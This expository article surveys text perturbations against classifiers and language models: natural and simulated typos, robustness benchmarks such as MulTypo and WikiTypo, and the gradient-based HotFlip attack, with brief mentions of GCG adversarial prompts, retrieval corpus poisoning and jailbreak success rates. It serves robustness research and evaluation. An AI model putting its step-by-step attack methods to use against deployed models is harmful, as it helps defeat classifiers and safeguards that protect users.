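# Typos, HotFlip edits and back-translation: text perturbations against language classifiers and models that read captions

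## How classifiers and image-text models read words, and how attacks are measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" for an email, "favourable" for a film review or "abusive" for a comment. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on examples that people have labelled. They can be very accurate on clean test sets and still change their answer after a trivial change of wording. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but the label became positive when "film" was changed to "films".

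A perturbation is a small change to an input that should leave its correct label the same. Some perturbations are natural noise, meaning unintentional errors by people or machines, such as a keyboard slip or a scanner confusing "rn" with "m". Others are adversarial edits, which someone finds by searching for a change that makes the model fail. Perturbations also affect systems that combine pictures with words, such as image search engines and filters for hateful memes.

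### From letters to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so every classifier first has to convert its text into numbers. A character-level model converts each letter into a one-hot vector, a list with one place for each letter of the alphabet, containing a 1 in that letter's place and 0s elsewhere. A word-level model does the same with a fixed vocabulary of whole words. Most current language models use a program called a tokeniser to split text into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list.

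The network then replaces each one-hot vector with the embedding learned for that unit, a list of often several hundred numbers. Units used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. Further layers combine the embeddings, and the last layer produces a probability for each label.

If someone types "youneg" for "young", a character-level model receives six one-hot vectors instead of five. All the original letters are still there, though the "g" has moved one place along. A word-level model has no entry for "youneg", so it substitutes a general marker for unknown words and loses the word altogether. In a subword example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), the tokeniser keeps "young" as one token but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with age.

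Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the size of this effect across five families of tokeniser. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained four models the same way, one character-level and three subword-based, and tested how well each judged the similarity of two sentences. With about one character in ten replaced at random, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean score and the subword models kept 49–55%. With one word in ten deleted, all four kept 85–90%.

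That comparison includes only one character-level model, and the number of disturbed tokens is only part of the explanation. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed the same number of tokens, a word edit still shifted the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that keep whole words as tokens also tend to be more vulnerable to single-character errors than those that split text into smaller pieces, because the smaller pieces more often stay intact.

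### Levels of change and ways of choosing one

Perturbations come at three levels. Character-level perturbations insert, delete, replace or swap letters, as in "flim" for "film". Word-level perturbations delete a word or replace it with another, often a near-synonym, such as "movie" for "film". Sentence-level perturbations reword the text as a whole, for example by translating it into German and back. Usage varies; Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, apply "sentence-level" to attacks that insert a new sentence, and they add a multi-level class for attacks that mix the levels.

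The same kind of edit can be chosen in different ways. A researcher can collect real mistakes or generate random ones from a rule, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. An attacker can send altered texts to the model and keep the edits that lower its confidence in the right answer. With access to the model's internals, the attacker can also use gradients to find promising edits without trying every one. Collected and random errors help estimate how often ordinary mistakes cause failures, while a search estimates what a determined attacker can achieve. A model that copes with ordinary mistakes may still fail badly against edits found by search.

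An attacker's access to the model limits the choice of method. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. An attacker who cannot query the target can build examples against a different model and hope they transfer, meaning they also fool the target. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, point out that open-source models are particularly exposed to white-box attacks because anyone can download them.

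### The attack as a search

The aim of an attack can be expressed mathematically using the loss, a quantity from training that measures how wrong a network's prediction is. The usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.61. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the calculation rises. Training uses the gradient for the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

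An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the text to push the loss up. If S is the original text, y its correct label, f the model, L the loss and N(S) the set of altered texts that the rules permit, the attacker wants to

maximise L(f(S′), y) over all texts S′ in N(S).

With white-box access, an attacker can use input gradients to estimate which swaps are most promising, and HotFlip chooses its character edits this way. These estimates are only approximate because gradients describe the effect of a tiny change, but a letter can only be replaced outright.

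The result then depends on how the neighbourhood N(S) is defined. For character edits, N(S) usually contains the texts within a maximum Levenshtein distance of S. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The distance from "young" to "youneg" is 1, for the inserted "e". The distance from "young" to "yuong" is 2, because swapping the "o" and "u" counts as two substitutions. A single typing slip can therefore use two of the attacker's allowed edits.

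Even a small number of edits allows many possible texts. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) count these texts by treating both the letters and the gaps before, between and after them as positions. "Young" has five letters and six gaps, and each of these eleven positions can hold any of 26 letters or nothing, which gives at most 27 × 11 = 297 texts within one edit. The sentences in their film-review test set have about 214 positions on average, which gives close to 5,800 candidates with the same alphabet. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of edits, so attackers rarely try them all. A common shortcut is greedy search, which makes the most damaging single edit, keeps it and looks for the next.

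*TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library of text attacks, divides an attack into four components. A goal function tests whether the model has failed, constraints determine which altered texts are allowed, a transformation generates candidates, and a search method selects among them. Two attacks with the same search method can therefore differ greatly in which altered texts they allow.

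### Whether the text still means the same

A text can change meaning even when the edit distance is small. Substituting one character turns "a cat in the garden" into "a car in the garden", and a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake. An attack therefore counts against a model only if the altered text is valid, that is, if a human reader would still give it the original meaning and the correct label.

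Morris and colleagues break the requirement into four constraints, illustrated with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the meaning constraint. "Shall I compares thee" violates grammar. A heavily garbled version violates overlap because too many characters differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but may make a reader suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the situation. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, whereas character attacks can use misspellings as long as a reader can easily undo them.

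A perturbation can change a sentence's correct label without changing its meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" may change the correct label.

### Counting successes

Two measures are the most common. The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified texts that the attack makes the model misclassify. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly after an attack limited to a set budget.

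If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 63 of those 90, the success rate is 63/90, or 70%, and adversarial accuracy is 27/100, or 27%. The same experiment has a success rate of 63% if the 63 flips are divided by all 100 reviews, and 73% if the 10 reviews that were wrong from the start also count as successes.

Even under the standard definition, an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the classifier's clean accuracy. Suppose a weaker classifier gets only 60 of the 100 reviews right and the attack flips 33 of those 60. The success rate is 55%, which makes this classifier look more robust than the one with a 70% rate. But both end with 27 correct answers, and the weaker classifier's rate is lower only because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

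Differences in the number of edits allowed cause larger distortions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used their character-level method, Charmer, to attack a BERT classifier trained on film-review sentences. The attack succeeded on about 64% of the sentences with a single edit and on all of them with up to ten, although it needed only about 1.5 edits on average. Success rates measured under different edit limits therefore can't fairly show that one attack is better than another.

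Validity rules have a similar effect. Morris and colleagues kept the search procedure of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, but tightened its tests for meaning and grammar. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so much of the original figure had come from permissive rules.

The problem persists in work on newer attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine attack success rates in AI safety testing, mainly for prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. They argue that many published conclusions rest on comparing rates that aren't comparable or on measurements with low validity.

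### Models that take pictures and captions

An image-text model takes both a picture and words. Often the words are a caption, a short text that describes the picture. The best-known design is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two separate encoders. One turns an image into an embedding and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Comparing the two is then a matter of cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

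sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training works on batches of N image-text pairs. It raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false pairs, which match each image with the text from every other pair. The trained model can also classify images without further training. The text encoder embeds a description of each possible label, and the model picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

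CLIP's text encoder lower-cases captions and splits them into subword tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. Changing capitals therefore has no effect, but a misspelt caption can break into unfamiliar pieces, just as a misspelt review can.

Other models add a fusion module in which words and image regions interact before the model produces its output. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, in which an image encoder and a text encoder first produce separate embeddings, and training pulls matching pairs together much as in CLIP. A third encoder then combines the two through cross-attention, which lets each word draw on the parts of the image most relevant to it, and estimates the probability that the image and text belong together. *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2022) introduced TCL, which has the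 same three encoders. Its training adds comparisons within each medium, so that two altered views of one image also get similar embeddings.

The standard test for these models is image-text retrieval. In text-to-image retrieval, the model ranks a collection of images against a caption, and in image-to-text retrieval it ranks captions against an image. CLIP ranks by cosine similarity alone. ALBEF and TCL shortlist candidates by similarity and then re-rank them with the fusion module's matching score, so an edited caption can cause errors at either step. On Flickr30K, which has about 31,000 photographs, Li and colleagues found that re-ranking raised average recall in text-to-image retrieval from about 91% to about 94%.

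Recall@K, or R@K, is the share of queries for which a correct item appears among the first K results. Papers usually report R@1, R@5 and R@10, and some, such as *HADA* (2023), add them up into a single score called RSum. On Flickr30K, finding a caption for an image is easier than finding the image for a caption, because each image has five captions. Sogi, Shibata and Terao (2024), in *Object-Aware Query Perturbation for Cross-Modal Image-Text Retrieval*, describe the usual rule, under which an image query counts as correct if at least one of the five captions is in the top K, whereas a caption query has only one right image. The best ALBEF model scored 95.9% at R@1 from image to text and 85.6% from text to image.

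The rule matters for attacks on captions because an edit that ruins one caption ruins the whole query in text-to-image retrieval, but in image-to-text retrieval the image can still be matched to any of its four other captions. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore reports separate success rates for the two directions, both at R@1, where an attack succeeds if the top result is not a correct match.

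## Typing errors and collected misspellings

To measure how ordinary mistakes affect a model, researchers need texts that contain such mistakes and clean versions of the same texts. Such pairs are scarce, so researchers usually insert errors into clean text. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) inserted recorded misspellings and artificial errors into the same sentences. Their experiment became the reference point for work on natural noise, although it tested translation systems rather than classifiers.

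### Real and artificial errors in the same sentences

Belinkov and Bisk tested how systems translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They collected natural errors from existing records of corrections, using Wikipedia's edit history for French, essays by non-native speakers for Czech, and both Wikipedia and language learners for German. From these they listed words with their recorded misspellings, about 65,000 words for French but only 1,344 for German. In the test texts, they replaced every listed word with one of its misspellings, picked at random, which changed 40–51% of the words.

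They also made four kinds of synthetic noise, shown here on the word "noise":

- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters but leaves the first and last alone ("nosie").
- Middle scramble shuffles everything between the first and last letters ("nisoe").
- Full scramble shuffles the whole word ("iones").
- Keyboard noise replaces one letter with an adjacent key ("noide").

Full scramble and keyboard noise affected every word, while the other two affected every word of at least four letters.

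Three systems translated the altered texts. Char2char reads single characters, Nematus reads subword tokens, and charCNN builds a representation of each word from its letters. Belinkov and Bisk scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Source language and system | Clean | Natural | Swap | Keyboard | Full scramble |
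|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Every system lost more than half of its score on text with natural errors. Scores fell further with synthetic noise, but it also changed more words, so we can't conclude from the table that a real misspelling does less damage than an artificial one. The low scores for full scramble are also weak evidence against the systems, because a human might not recover "noise" from "iones" either. Middle scramble is a fairer test. A native German speaker had no trouble translating a sentence scrambled that way, while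 all three systems produced nonsense.

Spelling correction helped only a little. Belinkov and Bisk ran the misspelt texts through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion each time and passed the result to Google Translate. In German, the misspellings had lowered BLEU from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it to 25.0. In Czech, correction made the translations slightly worse.

These figures don't apply to classifiers. A translation system has to translate every word, so each misspelling can spoil part of the output, while a classifier outputs a single label that it can often predict from the intact words. The study's influence comes from its design, which compared real and artificial errors in the same texts, and from the code and data Belinkov and Bisk released for generating the noise.

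### What training on one noise did for another

Belinkov and Bisk next trained charCNN on noisy text and tested each version on every kind of noise. These are the BLEU scores for French:

| Training text | Clean test | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Full scramble and keyboard | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
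| Natural | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model handled the kind of noise it was trained on and almost no other. The only exception was training on full scramble, which also protected against swaps and middle scramble. No mixture of synthetic errors helped much with natural ones. Training on natural errors did help, but it lowered the score on clean text by almost 14 points. That gain is probably overstated, because the training and test errors came from the same list and the model could memorize particular misspellings.

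Belinkov and Bisk also tried a different remedy, a model that ignores letter order by representing each word as the average of its letters' embeddings. Scrambling a word therefore doesn't change its representation. Such a model can't distinguish "form" from "from", although Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that relatively few English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored. In French, the averaging model scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled text, but only 4.3 on keyboard noise and 12.6 on natural errors.

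To see why synthetic training failed, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the four synthetic methods is designed to produce either kind of error, and none can shorten a word.

### Adding deletions and insertions

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with similar data. In training, they left 60% of words unchanged and gave each of four errors a 10% chance: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one with a random letter, or swapping two neighbouring letters. They drew new errors on each pass through the training text and used natural errors only for testing.

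Inserting natural errors wherever the lists allowed cut the German score of the model trained on clean text from 34.2 to 12.5. The model trained on synthetic noise scored 23.3 on the same misspelt text, recovering half of the loss. The share recovered was 28% for French and about 20% for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

Karpukhin and colleagues then left out one kind of error at a time. Leaving out deletions lowered the German score on misspelt text from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps hardly changed it. The drop fits Belinkov and Bisk's data, in which a third of the German errors examined were missing letters. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, so the network depends less on each letter being in its usual place. Their network and amount of noise differed from Belinkov and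 Bisk's, but they kept both fixed when comparing results with and without deletions.

Synthetic training produced large gains only on heavily misspelt text. With natural errors in 2.4% of the German words, the model trained on clean text lost about 1.5 points, and synthetic training made a difference of 0.2. With errors in 9.7% of the words, the model trained on clean text lost 6.3 points, and synthetic training made a difference of 3.4.

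On MTNT, a translation test set of Reddit posts, synthetic training had no clear effect. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. The posts differ from standard text mostly in slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which single-letter edits do not resemble. Misspellings are not the main difficulty. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) cites an estimate that they affect about 2% of the English words.

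### Simulated errors as a stand-in for real ones

Simulated errors can therefore partly replace real ones in training if they include the operations that produce real mistakes. They can still miss a large share of those mistakes. Czech learners' essays contain wrong inflections, confused consonants and colloquial forms. Random letter edits imitate none of these well, which may be why Czech regained the least.

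Simulated typos are also an uncertain substitute for real ones in testing. In an experiment from *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a language model solved 76.5% of a set of school maths problems when the text contained misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common errors, but only 37% when it contained swapped letters. Testing with swapped letters alone would give a much worse impression of how the model handles ordinary typing. The two conditions differed in more than realism, though, because the Wikipedia list has no entries for numerals and so left the quantities in each problem unchanged.

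The models have also changed. Peters and Martins call extreme sensitivity to noise the "conventional wisdom" since Belinkov and Bisk, and they tested whether it still held. They swapped letters in a growing share of the words in English sentences and scored the French translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. All four of their systems scored about 88 on clean text. They then fitted a line to estimate how many points each system would lose if every word contained a swap. The estimated loss was 71 points for a conventional system trained from scratch on this language pair, 22 for NLLB, a much larger translation model that covers 202 languages, and 4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

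None of the open models in the comparison uses a technique designed for robustness, so Peters and Martins could not trace the improvement to one. Size and multilingual training don't explain it either. Of two multilingual models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, one was nearly as sensitive to noise as the conventional system, while the other was about as robust as the larger NLLB. At least for letter-level noise, the collapse that Belinkov and Bisk observed in 2017 does not fairly describe later systems.

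### Collected misspellings and classifiers

In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) tested classification on collected misspellings. They built the collection, WikiTypo, by searching Wikipedia's edit history in six languages for words that editors had replaced with others at an edit distance of one. They then trained nine multilingual models on clean examples and tested them on texts in which roughly 9–15% of the words were misspelled.

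One task was XNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over languages, accuracy fell by 4.4 to 6.5 points. On the other task, sorting requests to a voice assistant into seven types, accuracy fell by less than one point. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues point out that XNLI's texts are about three times as long and so contained about three times as many errors. The requests are also easier to classify. Accuracy on them is near 99% without typing errors, and a single word such as "album" can be enough to identify the type.

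Some of the XNLI losses may not reflect weaknesses in the models, because some of the altered texts are invalid. WikiTypo includes one-letter Wikipedia edits that aren't spelling corrections, such as the German pair "hören" (to hear) and "hörten" (heard).

### MulTypo's simulated typist

A more recent approach simulates typing more carefully. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MulTypo, a program that generates errors from the keyboard layouts of twelve languages, including English, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. The user sets a typo rate, where 10% means one error for every ten words. For each error, MulTypo makes three random choices.

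1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely as a four-letter word. After each error it halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors out.
2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between. In "young", the "o" has a chance of 1 in 6 and the "g" a chance of 1 in 3.
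3. It picks an operation. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%.

MulTypo replaces a character only with the key immediately to its left or right on the same row. It transposes two letters only if a ten-finger typist hits them with different hands, since such slips tend to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It leaves digits and number words unchanged because changing a quantity would change the correct answer.

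Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. Half of the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive generator's. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

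### What the typos did to 18 models

The test covered 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Half were base models, and the other half were the same models further trained to follow instructions. The five tasks were XNLI, reading comprehension, general-knowledge questions, school maths problems and translation. Typos appeared in the test items but not the instructions.

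XNLI, the classification task, was comparatively robust to typos. The instruction-trained Qwen models kept nearly all of their accuracy at a typo rate of 10%, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70%. Maths accuracy fell more, with Qwen's average dropping from about 40% to about 27% at the highest rate. Part of the difference may be that guessing among XNLI's three labels already gives about 33%, so a model that scores in the fifties has fewer points to lose.

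Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. At a typo rate of 10%, the relative loss across all tasks fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in the OLMo family. Qwen showed no such trend, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. Instruction training raised scores on clean text, but it often left the drop under noise as large as before or made it larger.

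Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to five. Gemma's and Qwen's scores rose with up to three examples, but the gap between scores on clean and misspelt text stayed nearly the same. The examples also contained typos, with their answers left unchanged, so showing the models how to answer misspelt questions did not make them more robust.

To check MulTypo against real mistakes, Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model the same tasks with errors from WikiTypo and from the naive generator. MulTypo had the mildest effect of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons, although they conclude that its effect generally lies between the other two. On maths problems with a typo rate of 70%, the model scored 38.8% with MulTypo, 16.4% with WikiTypo and 12.0% with naive errors. On XNLI at a rate of 10%, all three scores lay between 55.8% and 57.7%. MulTypo may therefore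 understate the harm of real misspellings in heavily damaged text, although some of the gap is probably because WikiTypo's errors also change meaning.

MulTypo assumes a physical keyboard on which each key produces a letter, so it leaves out much of the world's typing. People usually write Chinese, for example, by typing the sound of a word and choosing from a list of characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) covers mistakes from a similar input method. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) covers errors inside Korean syllable blocks.

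### How many errors a model can absorb

Later experiments suggest that the damage depends on how the errors are spread. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths, programming and multiple-choice questions. Neighbouring-key errors lowered scores by 3.1 points on average and random-letter errors by 3.6, so keyboard layout made little difference. When the number of errors was raised for two of the models, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained one, then fell. Putting three errors each in 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as putting one each in 50%, because a reader can guess a word with one wrong letter from its context but often not a word with three.

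Hu and colleagues also let one model, Qwen3-8B, write out its reasoning before answering. On 164 maths problems, neighbouring-key errors then lowered its score by 1.8 points, compared with 6.8 when it answered immediately. The sample is small, but it suggests that results for models that answer immediately may overstate how much these errors affect models that reason first.

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) put neighbouring-key errors into 10% of the words in seven kinds of French choice task, including review rating and language inference. Six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost between 0.9 and 4.0 points. Yu and colleagues checked validity more carefully than most, using two language models to screen every item and three people to check a sample. Across all the kinds of error they tested, correct answers turned wrong mainly where the model had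 only slightly preferred the right option to the next best one.

### Answers that flip in both directions

Average accuracy can hide such changes, because some errors turn a wrong answer into a right one. Tran (2026) gives a small demonstration of this in *perturber*. Perturber is an open-source service from IBM Research that applies one of 68 kinds of perturbation to a text. For the kinds that don't need a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always give the same output, so two studies of "typos" can use identical ones.

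Tran lists twelve questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, on which edits to the question changed a model's answer from right to wrong. The answer options stayed the same. After "What best describes skin?" became "Whaft best describeSS skin?", the chosen answer went from "flexible" to "brittle". Changing "of" to "off" in a question about which option is not a form of precipitation moved the answer from "wind" to "snow". Stretched letters or altered spacing flipped other answers. A separate language model classified every edited question as having kept its meaning.

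Tran selected these twelve flips because they were failures and doesn't name the models, so they can't be used to estimate how often failures occur. On average over all 1,172 questions, realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, stretched letters by 1.9, confusable words such as "off" for "of" by 0.9 and extra spaces by 0.3. The confusable words changed around fifty answers on each model, about 4% of the total, but the gains nearly offset the losses.

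However, flip counts need their own baseline. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed because of small variations in the computation. Tran's method should be less prone to this because the models only rank fixed options instead of writing out an answer.

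## HotFlip: choosing character edits from the model's gradient

Ordinary typing errors fall more or less at random, and most hit letters that matter little to a classifier's answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a white-box attack on character-level classifiers that finds the letters that matter most. The attack uses one backward pass through the network to estimate how much each possible replacement of each letter would raise the loss.

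### The score of a single flip

A character-level model receives each letter as a one-hot vector. Replacing letter a with letter b, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, changes two numbers in the input: the 1 in a's place becomes 0, and the 0 in b's place becomes 1. As a vector, the flip has −1 in a's place, +1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else, including every other position in the text:

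v = (0, …, −1, …, +1, …, 0).

If x is the original text, the altered text is exactly x + v.

The gradient of the loss L contains one partial derivative for each place in each one-hot vector, including the places that currently hold a 0. The derivative ∂L/∂x(b) is the rate at which the loss would rise if the number in b's place rose slightly above 0. No real text contains a tenth of a "b", but the network's formulas accept any number, so the derivative exists. Multiplying the gradient by v gives the directional derivative, the slope of the loss in the direction of the flip:

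L(x + v) − L(x) ≈ ∇L · v = ∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a).

HotFlip calculates this difference for every position and every letter and picks the largest. This takes one forward pass to compute the loss, one backward pass to compute the gradient, and then only subtraction.

Suppose a news classifier reads an article containing the word "mood". The invented values below give the gradient at each of the word's four positions, for only five letters of the alphabet.

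| Position and current letter | d | m | n | o | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "m" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2, "o" | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3, "o" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4, "d" | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A flip's score is the value for the new letter minus the value for the current one. Changing the final "d" to "n" has the highest score, 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1, but it produces "moon". Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out flips that produce a word in the vocabulary because these are more likely to alter the meaning. The next best flip, "d" to "p", produces "moop" and scores 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. Nearly half of that score comes from removing the "d", which was supporting the correct label.

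If the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.57, the loss was 0.56. The estimated loss for "moop" is then 0.56 + 0.9 = 1.46, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.23. To find the true loss, the attacker has to run the classifier on the altered text.

### Insertions, deletions and longer attacks

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips because the later letters of the word each move one place to the right. Inserting "p" before the "d" of "mood" gives "moopd". The fourth position changes from "d" to "p", and the fifth changes from a blank to "d". HotFlip treats a deletion the same way, except that the later letters move to the left.

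An edit's score is the sum of its flips' scores. If the invented gradient at the fifth position is 0.2 for "d" and 0.0 for a blank, the insertion scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, compared with 0.9 for replacing "d" with "p". But this sum favours edits with many flips, because their vectors are longer. HotFlip therefore divides each score by the length of the vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. The replacement then scores higher, at 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64 compared with 1.1/√4 = 0.55 for the insertion. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, later found that this normalisation made little difference.

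One edit is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search to choose several. Beam search keeps a set of partly edited texts, say ten, while a greedy search keeps only the best edit at each step. At each step, beam search computes a new gradient for each text, adds the score of every possible next edit to that text's running total, and keeps the ten texts with the highest totals. An edit that looks second-best at first can therefore still end up in the final text. In the 2018 work on translation, the search ranked texts by their true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit alone, which worked better than adding up estimates.

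For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols, a beam of 10 and a budget of 5 edits, HotFlip needs on the order of 10 × 5 = 50 forward passes and 50 backward passes. Scoring every replacement exactly would take about 200 × 70 = 14,000 queries for each of those 50 steps, or 700,000 in total. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, but HotFlip still needs thousands of times less computation.

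### When the estimate misleads

The score uses the slope of the loss at the original text and treats it as constant from one letter to the other. For example, if the loss on the path from a to b is 0.5 + 0.9t − 1.2t², with t going from 0 to 1, the slope at the start is 0.9 and HotFlip predicts a loss of 1.4 at b. The true loss there is 0.2, lower than the original 0.5, so the flip has made the model more confident in the correct answer. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models mishandle, attributes errors of this kind to the distance between the embeddings of the old and new tokens, with the estimate becoming less accurate as that distance grows.

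In their translation experiments, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou compared the estimated and true increases in loss after making the best flip in every word of a German sentence. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The estimate is therefore good enough to find harmful edits, but not to reliably find the most harmful one.

The same problem appears when the method swaps whole tokens. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) attacked models that search a collection of documents. The gradient ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. Later attacks therefore tend to use the gradient only to shortlist tokens, often a hundred or more, and then run the model on each one.

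Even a shortlist can leave out many useful edits. *ADAPT* (2026) examines the gradient estimate in GCG, a successor to HotFlip that searches for adversarial prompts. A gradient-free method found replacements that lowered the attacker's loss. A disproportionate share of these had top gradient ranks, but the rest were spread almost evenly across the middle ranks, where a shortlist would miss them.

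A model's owner can also make the gradient misleading on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier altered so that its gradients pointed to the first word of the text, whatever that word was. HotFlip changed the original classifier's prediction with one replacement in 31.7% of reviews. The attack still worked on the altered classifier, but it needed two replacements for a similar share of reviews because it usually wasted the first.

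### The AG's News experiment

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a CharCNN-LSTM, a type of classifier that predates today's language models. It builds a vector for each word using filters that respond to short sequences of letters, then processes the word vectors in order. They trained it on 120,000 AG's News articles labeled World, Sports, Business, or Science/Technology. They then attacked a tenth of the 7,600 test articles using a beam width of 10, changing at most 10% of the characters.

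Changing one letter was sometimes enough to change the classifier's label. It labelled an article about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as World news with 57% confidence. After "mood" became "mooP", it labelled the article as Science/Technology with 95% confidence. Its label for an article about British politics changed from World to Business, with 94% confidence, when "opposition" became "oBposition".

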